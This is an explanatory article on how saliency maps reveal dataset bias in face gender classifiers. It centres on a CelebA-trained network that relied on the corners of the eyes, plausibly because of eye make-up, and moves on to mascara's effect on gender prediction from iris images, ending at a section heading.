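# What saliency maps reveal about dataset bias in face gender classifiers

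## How saliency maps are made and what counts as a shortcut

A saliency map scores each part of an input image by its influence on a model's output. Researchers use these maps to find out which parts of a photograph an image classifier relies on, and sometimes discover a fault in its training photographs. Maps of one classifier, trained on pictures of celebrities to tell men from women, were brightest at the corners of the eyes, which the researchers took as a sign of eye make-up. Saliency mapping belongs to interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies what models learn. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that later debates over how to explain language models echo earlier ones over saliency maps.

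An image classifier is a program that assigns an image one of a fixed set of labels. It receives a photograph as a grid of numbers, usually three per pixel for red, green and blue. Most classifiers are neural networks, in which layers of simple arithmetic units turn these numbers into a score for each label, and a last step converts the scores into confidences between 0 and 1. With two labels, a confidence of 0.90 in "female" leaves 0.10 for "male", so the program outputs "female", though even a confident answer can be wrong. The network learns the rule that connects pixels to labels from a large set of labelled photographs, rather than from a programmer. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers by which each unit multiplies its inputs, until the outputs mostly agree with the labels. Any pixel pattern that helps match the labels can end up in the weights, whether or not the people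 who collected the photographs knew it was there.

A gender classifier labels an image, most often of a face, as male or female. Its training labels usually record how annotators judged a person's appearance. *Fairness Through Feedback* (Quaresmini and Zanotti, 2025) argues that appearance cannot settle a person's gender. It distinguishes sex, which concerns the body, from gender, which depends on how people identify themselves, and from gender expression, which is how they behave and present themselves to others. A photograph shows expression and some facial features that correlate with sex, but neither is an infallible sign of gender. One of the paper's examples is make-up, which few men in many contemporary Western cultures regularly wear visibly. This reflects social norms, and a man who does wear it is likely to meet disapproval.

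Their evidence includes a 2019 study by Scheuerman and colleagues, which tested four commercial services on photographs grouped by hashtag. On average, the services gave the matching label to 98.3% of photographs tagged as women and 97.6% of those tagged as men, but to 87.3% of those tagged as trans women and 70.5% of those tagged as trans men. They had no label for non-binary people. So appearance matches self-description often enough for a gender classifier to score very well overall, but the errors fall heavily on people whose appearance and self-description differ. High average accuracy therefore does not answer the objection. In practice, "women" and "men" in a face dataset are shorthand for two values of a label, and the words have that meaning in the counts below.

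### Four ways to make a saliency map

In the formulas below, $x$ is the image, $x_i$ is one of its pixel values and $f(x)$ is the score that the network gives to "female". The formulas largely follow *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), which puts the main methods into one notation.

The oldest and cheapest method is the input gradient:

$$S_i = \left|\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

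The gradient at a pixel measures how fast the network's score changes when that pixel's value changes very slightly and the others stay fixed. A single backward pass, the same calculation that training uses, computes it for every pixel at once. The map therefore shows sensitivity to tiny changes, which can differ from importance. Suppose the score for "female" has levelled off, so that slightly lighter lashes make no difference, although removing the lashes would lower it a good deal. The gradient there is close to zero, so the lashes appear dark on the map. Taking the absolute value also discards the gradient's direction, so a bright pixel may count towards either label.

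Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, divides up the score itself. It begins with $f(x)$ at the output and passes it back one layer at a time. Each unit $j$ holds some amount of the score, its relevance $R_j$, and shares this out among the units $i$ that fed into it, in proportion to what each contributed:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\, R_j, \qquad z_{ij} = x_i w_{ij}$$

Here $x_i$ is the output of unit $i$ (in the first layer, a pixel value) and $w_{ij}$ is the weight on its connection to unit $j$. If a unit with relevance 0.8 received contributions of 3 and 1, it passes back 0.6 and 0.2. The rule keeps the total relevance the same from layer to layer, so the pixels' relevances add up to the score. When positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, the denominator approaches zero and the shares become very large. Practical versions add a small constant to the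 denominator or give extra weight to positive contributions, and they often use different rules in different layers. "LRP" is therefore a family of methods, and a map is hard to interpret without knowing which rules produced it. Under some of these rules, an input with no effect on the output can still receive relevance, as Sarpong and Commey point out.

Grad-CAM works on a late layer of the network in place of the pixels. In a convolutional network, the standard design for images over most of the past decade, such a layer holds a stack of small grids called feature maps, each recording how strongly some learned pattern is present at each place. Grad-CAM weights every feature map $A^k$ by the average gradient of the class score with respect to it, adds them up and sets negative values to zero:

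$$L_{uv} = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k A^k_{uv}\Big), \qquad \alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{u,v}\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial A^k_{uv}}$$

The indices $u$ and $v$ run over the $Z$ cells of the grid. A cell is bright if patterns that raise the score for "female" are strongly present there. Software then stretches the small grid over the photograph, producing smooth coloured blobs that look more precise than they are. *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA* (Park and He, 2026) applies Grad-CAM to faces of 224 by 224 pixels using a network called ResNet-18. The network's last feature maps measure 7 by 7, so each cell corresponds to a block of 32 by 32 pixels, which is about large enough to cover an eye and its lashes on a cropped face.

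Cutting off the negative values creates another problem for gender classifiers with a single output for "male", because the standard formula then gives a usable map only for images the network labels male. In *Attention IoU*, Serianni, Zhu and colleagues (2025) avoid this by taking the gradient of the output's absolute value, which highlights features that support either answer.

All three of these methods need access to the inside of the network. Occlusion does not. It covers one patch $p$ of the image at a time, usually with a plain colour, and records the fall in the score:

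$$S_p = f(x) - f(x \text{ with } p \text{ covered})$$

Sliding the patch across the whole image gives an occlusion map. The method is slow because the network must run once for each patch position, but it works on any classifier that returns a score, including a commercial service. It also changes the image and measures the effect on the score. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* that gradient methods do not directly measure cause and effect between a region and the output. Their own method also masks regions, but it searches for informative combinations of them.

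Take a photograph to which a gender classifier gives a confidence of 0.90 in "female", and use that confidence as $f(x)$. With a patch over the outer corner of one eye, the confidence falls to 0.55. With the patch over the mouth it falls to 0.80, and with the patch over a piece of background, to 0.89. The scores are

$$0.90-0.55=0.35, \qquad 0.90-0.80=0.10, \qquad 0.90-0.89=0.01$$

and the occlusion map is bright at the eye corner, dim at the mouth and almost black in the background. The output stays "female" throughout, because 0.55 is still more than half. A large score on the map need not mean that the label would have changed.

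The 0.35 shows that covering the eye corner affects this classifier, on this photograph, more than covering the mouth does. It doesn't show which feature of the eye corner mattered, because the patch hid eyeliner, lashes, the end of the brow and the surrounding skin all at once. A network that relied on eyeliner could produce the same 0.35 as one that relied on the shape of the brow. A smaller patch might separate the brow from the lid, but it would hardly separate eyeliner from lashes, which occupy nearly the same pixels. Separating those two requires changing the image in a different way, such as by photographing the same face with and without eyeliner.

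Every saliency map, including those made with finer methods, assigns its scores to locations in the image. Serianni and colleagues note that a Grad-CAM map carries no information about shape, colour or texture, and that two classifiers that use different features of the same region can have matching maps. Park and He decline for the same reason to name the traits behind the bright areas in their maps.

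Occlusion can also mislead, because a face with a grey square on it resembles nothing in the training data, and some of the fall in confidence may come from the square itself. Covering one patch at a time can also miss a cue that appears twice. If both eyes have the same mascara, hiding one of them may barely change the confidence, and the map will understate the mascara's effect.

A saliency map describes one image, so to describe a model, researchers average the maps of many images into an aggregate map. This only makes sense if the eyes, nose and mouth sit at roughly the same pixels in every image. The aggregate also depends on which images are included. Park and He used the 64 highest-scoring images in each of four groups, and they caution that the results describe those images and not the groups as a whole. There are also doubts about the faithfulness of all these maps, meaning how well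 they reflect what the model's output depends on.

### CelebA and its labels

Most of the evidence on make-up and gender classifiers involves CelebA, a collection of 202,599 images of 10,177 people, according to MMLAB's dataset page, *Large-scale CelebFaces Attributes (CelebA) Dataset*. (Serianni and colleagues print 2,022,599, which has an extra digit by mistake.) Each image has 40 yes-or-no labels, including Smiling, Eyeglasses, Heavy_Makeup, Wearing_Lipstick and Male, and the positions of five facial landmarks. Female has no label of its own and is recorded as "no" under Male. The dataset also comes in an aligned and cropped version, which suits aggregate maps.

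In *Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild*, which introduced the dataset, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2014) describe the pictures as the work of professional photographers. They reported that their own system was 98% accurate on Male and 90% accurate on Heavy_Makeup. They also located the regions that mattered to their network for various labels, and found that the region was local for Bags_Under_Eyes but spread over the face for Male.

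They say only that the labels came from "a professional labeling company". Nobody outside knows what instructions the annotators had, how many people looked at each picture, or how they handled doubtful cases. Park and He therefore treat Male as a perceived category, distinct from both biological sex and the gender a person would state.

Later researchers have tried to measure the quality of CelebA's labels. Wu, Bezold and colleagues (2022), in *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values*, had two annotators independently label the same 1,000 CelebA images. The two disagreed about Male on 23 images, lipstick on 133 and heavy make-up on 181. They disagreed about high cheekbones on 512, about as many as if they had tossed coins. The team then found 5,068 pairs of duplicate face images in CelebA and compared the dataset's labels for the two copies. Male differed in 12 pairs, lipstick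 in 159 and heavy make-up in 249. In a separate check of 100 images per label, *MAAD-Face* (2020) found 14 of the 40 labels more than 90% accurate and two below 70%.

By these measures, Male is one of the most consistent labels in the collection, though the agreement shows only that people judge appearance in similar ways. Wu and colleagues also found errors when they audited about a thousand images for this label. After settling disagreements by discussion, they rejected 4.2% of the "male" labels and only 0.18% of the "female" ones.

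Heavy make-up is much less clearly defined. *Bias Mimicking* (2022) reports a test in which three annotators saw 200 pairs of images and had to pick the image in each pair that was labelled as heavy make-up. They disagreed with the dataset 32.3% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. In *Fair Attribute Classification through Latent Space De-biasing*, Ramaswamy, Kim and Russakovsky (2020) found enough similar discrepancies to divide the labels into three groups: inconsistent labels, labels that depend on gender expression, and labels that do not. Even the last group contains labels, such as earrings, that are much more common on images of women.

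Although the make-up labels are noisy, they follow the gender label closely. Park and He calculate a correlation with Male of −0.667 for heavy make-up and −0.789 for lipstick, where −1 would mean that the two labels were perfect opposites. *Implicit Diversity in Image Summarization* (2019) reports that the share of women is 0.99 among images labelled for lipstick and rounds to 1.0 among those labelled for heavy make-up. The correlation for heavy make-up is well short of −1 mainly because many women in CelebA are not labelled as wearing it.

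### Shortcuts, counted on make-up

A spurious correlation is an association between a cue and a label that holds in a dataset without being part of what the label means. A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but fails when the data change. CelebA's make-up labels show how one can arise, and three published figures are enough to reconstruct the counts. The group sizes in *ExMap* (2024) add up to 84,434 images labelled male, those in *SwordBench* (2026) add up to 78,390 with heavy make-up, and Park and He's correlation of −0.667 then fixes how far the two groups overlap. If $m$ is the number of men with heavy make-up, the correlation between two yes-or-no labels is

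$$r=\frac{202{,}599\,m-84{,}434\times 78{,}390}{\sqrt{84{,}434\times 118{,}165\times 78{,}390\times 124{,}209}}$$

Setting $r=-0.667$ gives an $m$ of about 220. Rounding in the correlation leaves it anywhere between roughly 195 and 245.

| | Heavy make-up | No heavy make-up | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled female | about 78,200 | about 40,000 | 118,165 |
| Labelled male | about 220 | about 84,200 | 84,434 |
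| All | 78,390 | 124,209 | 202,599 |

A classifier that labels faces with heavy make-up female and all others male would be correct on about 162,400 of CelebA's 202,599 images, or 80%. But it would label everyone without make-up male.

A trained network does better than this rule. The official test set has 19,962 images, and a network with 98% accuracy mislabels the gender in about 400 of them. Even if all of those errors were among the roughly 4,200 images of women without heavy make-up, the network would still label about nine in ten of these women correctly, so it must use other cues. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) lists several that a network could combine, including beard, hairstyle, chin shape and eyebrow shape. Networks can therefore rely on make-up to different degrees, and high accuracy on CelebA does not show how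 much a given network does.

Images that break the correlation could reveal a shortcut. In the table, these are the 40,000 women without heavy make-up and the 220 men with it. Research papers, including *Unsupervised Learning of Unbiased Visual Representations* (2022), often call them "bias-conflicting" samples. During training, a network sees tens of thousands of women without heavy make-up, so it can learn that such a face need not be male. But only about 3 in every 1,000 faces with heavy make-up are labelled male, so a network that infers "female" from heavy make-up is rarely wrong. Some of the 220 men may also be mislabelled. If 4.2% of all the "male" labels in CelebA are wrong, as the audit by Wu and colleagues suggests, about 3,500 images are affected, many times the number of men with heavy make-up.

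The correlation between make-up and the Male label may not be spurious. The label records annotators' judgments of appearance, and they may well have relied on make-up themselves. Make-up is therefore a legitimate cue for predicting how those annotators would label another celebrity portrait. It becomes a shortcut when someone uses the classifier on people who dress and groom themselves differently, or treats its output as a statement about who is a woman. Whether make-up is a shortcut thus depends on how the classifier is used, but the term is usually apt because gender classifiers are seldom used only on celebrity portraits.

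A correlation between a cue and a label may also come from a confounder, a further variable tied to both. Suppose that a collection took most of its pictures of women from film premieres and most of its pictures of men from football matches. The occasion would then be tied to both make-up and the gender label, and a network might use stage lighting or evening dress when an observer who saw the correlation suspected make-up. The *Reproducibility study* instead uses "confounder" for the misleading cue itself. In its example, the network has to recognise blond hair, and the person's gender is the cue rather than the label. CelebA also makes that shortcut possible, since its training images include 22,880 blond women and 1,387 blond men, according to *ExMap*.

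Average accuracy hides failures on discordant examples because there are few of them. Researchers therefore divide the test images into subgroups by label and cue. For make-up and gender, these are the four inner cells of the table. They then report worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the subgroup where the model does worst. The one-rule classifier scores 80% on average and 0% on its worst group, and a trained network can come close to that. *Unsupervised Learning of Debiased Representations with Pseudo-Attributes* (2021) reports that an ordinary network trained to recognise heavy make-up, with gender as the potential shortcut, scored 90.8% overall and 17.4% on its worst group.

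A figure this low may still rest on very few pictures. *Bias Mimicking* finds only nine photographs in the group of men with heavy make-up in a test set from earlier work on the same task. Its authors could not tell whether the man was wearing heavy make-up in four of them, and three of the other five showed the same man from different angles. They dropped the task from their experiments. Serianni and colleagues keep worst-group accuracy but leave out any group that makes up less than 1% of the test images, which would exclude men with heavy make-up from most tests on CelebA.

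## A celebrity-trained classifier that relied on the corners of the eyes

In *Canonical Saliency Maps*, John, Balasubramanian and Jawahar (2021) studied which parts of the face matter to a network for a given task. They tried their method on five tasks: recognising a person, and judging gender, age, expression and head pose. They were surprised by the gender map, which was brightest at the corners of the eyes.

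The team first applied the standard saliency methods to a face recognition network, and most of the resulting maps were of little use. Gradient maps scattered bright pixels all over the face. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, outlined the features crisply, but the outlines hardly depended on the label the map was supposed to explain. Grad-CAM and two of its descendants, Grad-CAM++ and Score-CAM, did depend on the label, but they mostly highlighted a vague area in the middle of the face. In a photograph of a dog in a garden, a blob over the dog is at least some evidence that the network isn't relying on the grass. But face photographs usually reach a classifier already cropped, with a single face in the centre, so a central blob shows only that the network used the face, not which part of it. Occlusion maps gave the most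 useful detail, and the team built on those.

### From covered patches to a map of the whole model

The method first locates each part of the face in the photograph, using a separate network, PR-Net, to fit a three-dimensional model to it. The model consists of numbered points, and each number refers to the same place on every face. Point 5,000, for example, might always be the outer corner of the left eye, whichever way the person is facing. The team fitted the same points to a standard face, seen from the front and without expression, so every point has one position in the photograph and another on the standard face.

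The software then makes an occlusion map, but centres each patch on one of these points. For point $n$, it sets a patch of 15 by 15 pixels to zero and records the drop in confidence in the correct label as the score $S_n$. The patch is about a fifth the area of a 32 by 32 block in the Grad-CAM example above, so it can roughly separate the corner of an eye from its centre. Larger patches gave fuzzier maps with the same general pattern.

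Each score goes onto the standard face, in a patch around the same point. This creates a problem of density. In a flat picture of a face, the points crowd together where the cheeks and temples curve away from the camera, and they are sparse on the nose. A pixel near the edge of the face lies under many overlapping patches and collects many scores. The team corrected for this by dividing by the number of patches:

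$$P(q)=\frac{1}{K(q)}\sum_{n\,:\,q\in B_n} S_n$$

where $q$ is a pixel of the standard face, $B_n$ is the patch around point $n$ on that face and $K(q)$ is the number of patches that cover $q$. Suppose that 20 patches cover a pixel at the temple and each lowers the confidence by 0.02, while 5 patches cover a pixel on the nose and each lowers it by 0.06. The sums are 0.40 and 0.30, so the temple would look more important. After the division the values are 0.02 and 0.06, and the nose is three times as bright as the temple. In an example in the paper, the nose stayed dark until the team made this correction.

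The result is a canonical saliency map of one photograph. These maps all have the same layout, so the software can average them into an aggregate map of the model even if the people in the photographs face different directions.

John and colleagues drew their photographs from a random sample of 22,000 CelebA images. They also used a different collection, Labeled Faces in the Wild, to compare their full alignment with a simpler one based on a few landmarks and with no alignment. The full alignment did best on all their measures.

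They found that far fewer images were enough. For the recognition network, the pattern was clear after 100 random photographs, and the average hardly changed beyond 1,000. They took this as a sign that face networks consistently rely on a few features, but the stability shows only that the average is well measured. The sampling error of an average over 1,000 images is about 3% of the spread between individual maps ($1/\sqrt{1000}\approx 0.03$), so the average settles down even when the maps differ a great deal, and the paper notes that individual occlusion maps do vary widely. Averaging also wouldn't remove a bias common to all the maps.

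The map's points cover only the face, not the hair, neck or background, so a classifier could depend on long hair more than on anything the map shows. The method also cannot score the far side of a turned head. The authors consider this harmless because a part missing from the photo cannot have affected the label. But their algorithm gives zero to any pixel that no patch reached, which would, if anything, make the average too low for parts that are often out of view, such as the outer corner of an eye.

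### The eye corners and the make-up photographs

The gender classifier was a VGG-16, a convolutional network with 16 layers of weights. The team started with VGG-Face, a version that already recognised people, and trained it further on CelebA's gender label. *Interpretation and Analysis of Deep Face Representations* (John, 2024), the first author's doctoral thesis, reports that it reached 98.37% accuracy on test images. The classifier's saliency map was brightest at the corners of the eyes. The team had expected it to be bright around the mouth, jaw and cheeks, where facial hair grows and where men's and women's bones differ.

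The maps for the other tasks make it unlikely that the method simply favours eyes. The networks for pose, expression and age had the same architecture and starting point as the gender network, and were also trained on CelebA images. Yet the pose map was brightest on the nose, the expression map highlighted the mouth and the space between the eyebrows, and the age map spread over much of the face.

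John and colleagues attributed the network's reliance on the corners of the eyes to its training photographs. Celebrities wear a lot of make-up, and the researchers suggested that the network had learned to use eye make-up as a cue for gender. They presumed that it would do badly on people with different make-up habits.

To test the idea, the researchers collected a few web photographs of people with and without eye make-up and ran them through the classifier. Its confidence in "male" was always lower when a man wore make-up. Its confidence in "female" was lower when a woman wore none, but the drop was smaller. Some drops were large enough to change the label, especially for men of Asian origin, and East Asian men most of all. The researchers concluded that eye make-up significantly affects this classifier and that the effect is skewed by ethnicity. They added that similar reliance might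 explain why many commercial services fail more often on women and on some ethnic groups.

The flipped labels are weaker evidence about ethnicity than they seem, because a flip depends on the starting confidence as well as the size of the drop. If make-up lowers the confidence in "male" by 0.30 for two men, one who drops from 0.95 to 0.65 is still labelled "male", while one who drops from 0.70 to 0.40 is labelled "female". The East Asian men may have started with lower scores for reasons unrelated to make-up, such as there being few East Asian men in the training data.

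However, adding make-up to a man moved the confidence much further than removing it from a woman, as it should if the network had learned a make-up shortcut from CelebA. By the counts in the table above, about 66% of the women in CelebA have the heavy make-up label, against 0.26% of the men. Heavy make-up is therefore about 250 times as common among the women, and a network that learned this would treat it as very strong evidence for "female". Its absence is only about three times as common among the men (99.7% against 34%), which is weak evidence for "male".

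Other differences between the photos could also explain the result. A man who posts a picture of himself in eye make-up may well have changed his lipstick, hair and lighting too, while a woman who posts one without make-up may keep the same long hair. The test could not separate these changes. Its authors call it qualitative, but write in their conclusion that they "confirmed the presence of the bias". John is more careful in the thesis, where the chapter summary says the focus on eye corners is "possibly due to dataset biases".

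That conclusion combines three claims: the classifier depends on the corners of the eyes, it does so because of the make-up there, and training on CelebA produced this dependence. Each claim needs its own evidence, which is strongest for the first, weaker for the second, and weakest for the third.

### How well the maps establish the region

The team checked the faithfulness of their maps by using them to darken photographs. If $H_i$ is the map's value at pixel $i$, on a scale from 0 to 1, the darkened photograph is

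$$E_i=(1-H_i)\,I_i$$

so a pixel with a value of 0.8 keeps a fifth of its brightness. The team scaled the maps so that each method had the same total to spend, since otherwise a map could win by darkening the whole face. The better map should cause the larger fall in confidence. If the classifier goes from 0.90 to 0.45, the drop is 50%, and the main measure is the average of these drops. Two further measures count how often darkening raised the confidence, which should be rare, and how often each method produced the largest fall.

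Canonical maps beat Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and Score-CAM on all three measures for all five tasks. The team fitted the same aggregate map onto each face, while the other methods made a new map for every photograph. The aggregate map's better results are good evidence that the classifier depends on much the same places in most faces. However, the test hides part of the face and measures the effect, which is also how occlusion maps are made. Grad-CAM measures something else, so it was bound to be at some disadvantage.

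The maps also passed a randomisation check, breaking down as the team replaced a network's trained weights with random ones. Serianni and colleagues used Grad-CAM on other networks trained on CelebA and found that the eyes, eyebrows and mouth mattered most for the Male label. Two quite different methods therefore highlight the eye region, though only one singles out the corners.

The paper gives only one gender map, which averages men and women together, and this remains a weakness. Average maps can differ a lot between groups. In the CelebA audit by Park and He, the maps for the label Attractive were bright around the nose and mouth for young women and on the forehead and mouth for young men. If the eye corners matter because of make-up, they should be bright mainly on women who wear it. Separate maps for women with and without heavy make-up would have tested this better than a few web photographs,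 and CelebA's labels already distinguish the two groups. A random 22,000 images contain about 8,500 women with heavy make-up and 4,300 without, far more than the thousand needed for a stable average.

The colour of the patch also matters. Pixels set to zero are black in an ordinary image, and a small black square at the corner of a man's eye could resemble heavy eyeliner. If the network associates eyeliner with women, the patch lowers its confidence in the correct label for men by adding that cue and for women by covering it.

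### Make-up or contrast

Even a perfect set of before-and-after photographs would not settle what the network had learned, because make-up exaggerates a difference that exists without it. In *A sex difference in facial contrast and its exaggeration by cosmetics*, Russell (2009) found that the eyes and lips are darker relative to the surrounding skin in women's faces than in men's, on average, and that cosmetics increased this contrast in the same women. Russell's demonstration *The illusion of sex* (2009) shows two versions of one androgynous face. People see the version with more contrast as a woman and the other as a man.

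The reason may lie in the skin more than in the eyes. Women tend to have lighter skin than men of the same population, and *Sexual Dimorphism*, a paper on the shape and colour of faces, suggests that the difference in contrast could be a by-product of this. A common way to express contrast is

$$C=\frac{L_{\text{skin}}-L_{\text{eye}}}{L_{\text{skin}}+L_{\text{eye}}}$$

where $L$ is brightness. With skin at 100 and the eye region at 60, the contrast is $40/160=0.25$. Eyeliner that darkens the eye region to 50 raises it to $50/150=0.33$. So does lighter skin at 120, with no make-up at all: $60/180=0.33$. A network that had only ever processed bare faces could learn that strong contrast around the eyes goes with the label "female". Eyeliner would then shift its output although no training image contained any. The web photographs cannot distinguish this network from one that had learned to detect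 make-up.

A larger experiment with photographs of the same people supports the same conclusion. For *Impact of Facial Cosmetics on Automatic Gender and Age Estimation* (2014), Chen, Dantcheva and Ross took images from YouTube tutorials in which 30 men made themselves up to look like women and 32 women made themselves up to look like men. They used two pictures of each person from before the makeup and two from after, cropped them to the face and ran them through three gender classifiers.

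| Classifier | Men labelled male, before | Men labelled male, after | Women labelled female, before | Women labelled female, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial software | 68.33% | 6.67% | 100% | 39.06% |
| AdaBoost | 78.33% | 30.0% | 53.13% | 9.37% |
| OpenBR | 55.0% | 15.0% | 71.88% | 46.87% |

The first row means that the commercial software labeled 41 of the 60 "before" pictures of men as male, and 4 of the 60 "after" pictures. Make-up changed the label of 39 of those 41.

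Eye make-up alone might have much smaller effects than these. The men covered their whole face with foundation, which hides stubble, and painted their lips as well as their eyes. The women drew on beards and moustaches. The experiment therefore shows that make-up can reverse a gender classifier's output, but not how much of this effect comes from the eyes. Chen and colleagues had pictures that could have helped separate the two. They had used software to give 51 women lipstick only, eye make-up only and full make-up in separate pictures, but they used these pictures to study age estimation, not gender.

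The AdaBoost classifier is the most informative of the three because it was so crude. It shrank each face to 24 by 24 pixels and combined 1,000 simple tests of whether one pixel was brighter than another by some margin. At that size an eyelash is far smaller than a pixel, so the classifier could not have recognised eyeliner or mascara as such. It could detect that one area was darker than another, and make-up still cut the share of men it labelled male from 78% to 30%. Part of that fall must come from make-up hiding stubble, but a classifier can still respond strongly to make-up without any part that specifically detects it.

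Whether a response to make-up is a fault depends partly on what one expects of the classifier. *Evaluation of the facial makeup impact on femininity*, a research poster, used a deep gender classifier to measure how much more feminine make-up made a woman look, based on how far the classifier's output moved towards "female". The poster treats this shift as agreement with human judgment, whereas John and colleagues treat it as bias. In other settings the response is plainly unwanted, such as when a system that is supposed to infer gender from the texture of the iris may be relying on mascara, a possibility raised in the title of *Gender-from-Iris or Gender-from-Mascara?*

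Eye make-up probably affects the CelebA-trained classifier. All the web photographs support this, and older classifiers with other designs also responded to make-up. Nobody has measured how much of the brightness at the eye corners comes from make-up and how much comes from lashes, brows, skin or the shape of the eye.

### CelebA's part in it

Retraining the same network on photographs matched for make-up and comparing the maps would directly test whether CelebA caused the dependence. John and colleagues did not do this, and left work on correcting such biases for the future. CelebA has enough photographs for the test, with about 40,000 of women and 84,000 of men that lack the heavy make-up label. If the eye corners were dark in the new map, make-up in the training data would be the natural explanation for the original result. If they stayed bright, they would have to carry other information.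 The comparison would be imperfect, because a face without the label may still have mascara on.

The team also made aggregate maps for three gender classifiers it had not trained, which allow an indirect comparison. FairFace was trained on images balanced for race, gender and age, DEX was trained on half a million pictures of celebrities from IMDb and Wikipedia, and CPG has yet another architecture. John reports that all four classifiers, including the team's own, depended mainly on the triangle formed by the eyes and nose and gave little weight to the mouth. So a classifier can depend broadly on the eye region without being trained on CelebA. The narrower focus on the corners of the eyes might require CelebA, since the maps did differ in detail, but the classifiers also differed in architecture and training method, and four networks are too few to separate these effects from those of the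 data. The team evaluated the classifiers on CelebA images, which further complicates the comparison because even the maps for a network trained on ordinary people came from photographs of celebrities in make-up.

Part of the dependence may also predate the training on CelebA. The network began as VGG-Face, and the map for recognising people was also bright around the eyes and nose. Fine-tuning usually keeps much of what a network has learned, so the gender classifier may have reused features for the eye region that were already well developed. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the networks for pose and expression also began as VGG-Face and ended up with different maps.

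Evidence from non-celebrity photographs makes it even harder to attribute the classifier's reliance on the eye region in general to CelebA. In *DeepGender*, Juefei-Xu, Verma and colleagues trained gender classifiers on about 89,000 images from five collections, some of them of police photographs, and tested them on about 400,000 mugshots. A network trained on full faces classified 97.66% of the mugshots correctly, and one trained only on the eye region (the "periocular region" in biometrics papers) classified 95.75% correctly. Discarding the mouth, jaw and cheeks, where John and colleagues had expected to find the main cues, lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points. When the researchers deleted 75% of the pixels at random, the eye-region network was more accurate than the full-face one, at 83.18% compared with 77.4%.

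The authors had chosen this region because earlier studies had found it the most useful part of the face for telling gender. Some of the women in the mugshots may have been wearing make-up, so the result does not show that the eye region is informative without it. But mugshots differ greatly from professional portraits of actresses, and a network that relies on the eye region in both is probably not responding only to the habits of celebrities.

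People also seem to rely on the eye region to judge gender. Zewdie and Konik (2015), in *Human Visual System Based Framework For Gender Recognition*, recorded the eye movements of 15 observers who were judging the gender of faces, and found that the eye region was most closely tied to the task. *Male or Female?*, a psychological study of how people sort faces by sex, cites several earlier studies that also favour the eye region. Eye tracking is weak evidence by itself, because people look at eyes whatever they are doing. In *Salient Facial Features from Humans and Deep Neural Networks*, Sun, Teoh and Guerzhoy (2020) asked online workers to mark the most distinctive feature of each of 17 actors, a task unrelated to gender, and the workers still kept choosing the area around the eyes. The maps of a network trained to recognise the same actors were more varied and included forehead wrinkles.

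A survey in *Canonical Saliency Maps* avoids this difficulty because it measured people's errors rather than where they looked. The team darkened photographs according to each of the four saliency methods, hid the surroundings and asked people whether the face was male or female or, for a second set of pictures, happy or sad. Each question used 12 photographs, which made 96 pictures across the four methods. The text gives the number of participants as 154, but the caption to the results gives 143. People made more mistakes on the pictures darkened according to the canonical maps than on those darkened according to the other three methods. *Canonical Saliency Maps* presents this as proof that its maps find the parts of the face that matter. For the gender pictures, hiding what the classifier used also made the task harder for people, who had not learned to tell men from women from CelebA.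 But they had learned it in a world where many women wear eye make-up and few men do, so the survey cannot separate the effect of make-up from that of the eyes themselves either.

The original study used convolutional networks. Much current work on images uses vision transformers, which divide a picture into patches and learn how the patches relate, or multimodal models, which process text as well as images. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the eye-corner experiment on either. The closest is *Physiognomy Revisited* (2026), which used image generators to alter photographs to make people look gay or straight. It then trained classifiers, including one built on a vision transformer, to tell the two sets apart, and measured how much each part of the face influenced the output. Skin and hair had the most influence. The result is only weak evidence about eye make-up and gender,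 because the label was different and the faces were artificial, but it identified hair as a cue, which a map confined to the face could not have done.

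## Gender predicted from iris images, and the effect of mascara

John and colleagues tested their suspicion about eye make-up on a few web photographs. Four years earlier, iris recognition researchers had tested a similar suspicion on thousands of images, labelling each one for make-up and retraining their classifiers with and without the images of made-up eyes.

An iris recognition system identifies people by the texture of the iris, the coloured ring around the pupil. Its camera uses near-infrared light, which lies just beyond the red end of the visible spectrum and brings out the texture even in dark eyes. If the system could also predict gender from the texture, it could skip about half of its database when searching for a match. Thomas and colleagues made the first attempt in *Learning to predict gender from iris images* (2007). They reported an accuracy of about 75%, or about 80% using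 only images of white people. Later figures were higher. In *Gender Classification from the Same Iris Code Used for Recognition* (2016), Tapia, Perez and Bowyer give just over 91% as the best result of their earlier work.

A link between gender and the appearance of the iris is biologically possible. Bobeldyk and Ross (2018), in *Analyzing Covariate Influence on Gender and Race Prediction from Near-Infrared Ocular Images*, cite medical research that found more Fuchs' crypts, small pits in the surface of the iris, in men than in women. But nobody who reported high accuracy had described how male and female irises differ, so the accuracy figures were the only evidence that gender could be predicted from the iris.

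### How lashes get into the iris texture

Before it can analyse the texture, the software has to segment the iris, which means finding the edge of the pupil and the outer edge of the iris. It then unwraps the ring between them into a rectangle of fixed size:

$$\mathbf{x}(r,\theta)=(1-r)\,\mathbf{x}_{\text{pupil}}(\theta)+r\,\mathbf{x}_{\text{outer}}(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ is the angle around the eye, $\mathbf{x}_{\text{pupil}}$ and $\mathbf{x}_{\text{outer}}$ are the points on the iris's inner and outer edges at that angle, and $r$ runs from 0 at the pupil to 1 at the outer edge. Each row of the rectangle is one ring of the iris. The rectangle is therefore the same size whether the pupil is wide or narrow, often 20 rows by 240 columns.

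Lids and lashes usually cover part of the iris. The software marks the covered points in an occlusion mask so that later steps can ignore them. It misses some lashes, which remain in the rectangular iris image as dark streaks. Mascara makes lashes thicker and darker, which strengthens these streaks, but it can also make lashes easier to detect, which enlarges the mask. In both cases, a classifier that receives only the iris image can pick up traces of mascara. Mascara is a confounder because it is correlated with the label "female" and also changes what the software measures as iris texture.

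The 2016 study by Tapia and colleagues contains a hint of this. They selected the bits that carried the most information about gender from the iris code, a string of 4,800 bits that recognition systems compute from the unwrapped iris. The selected bits corresponded to locations across the whole iris, but were denser where lids and lashes can cover it.

### The same person in training and test

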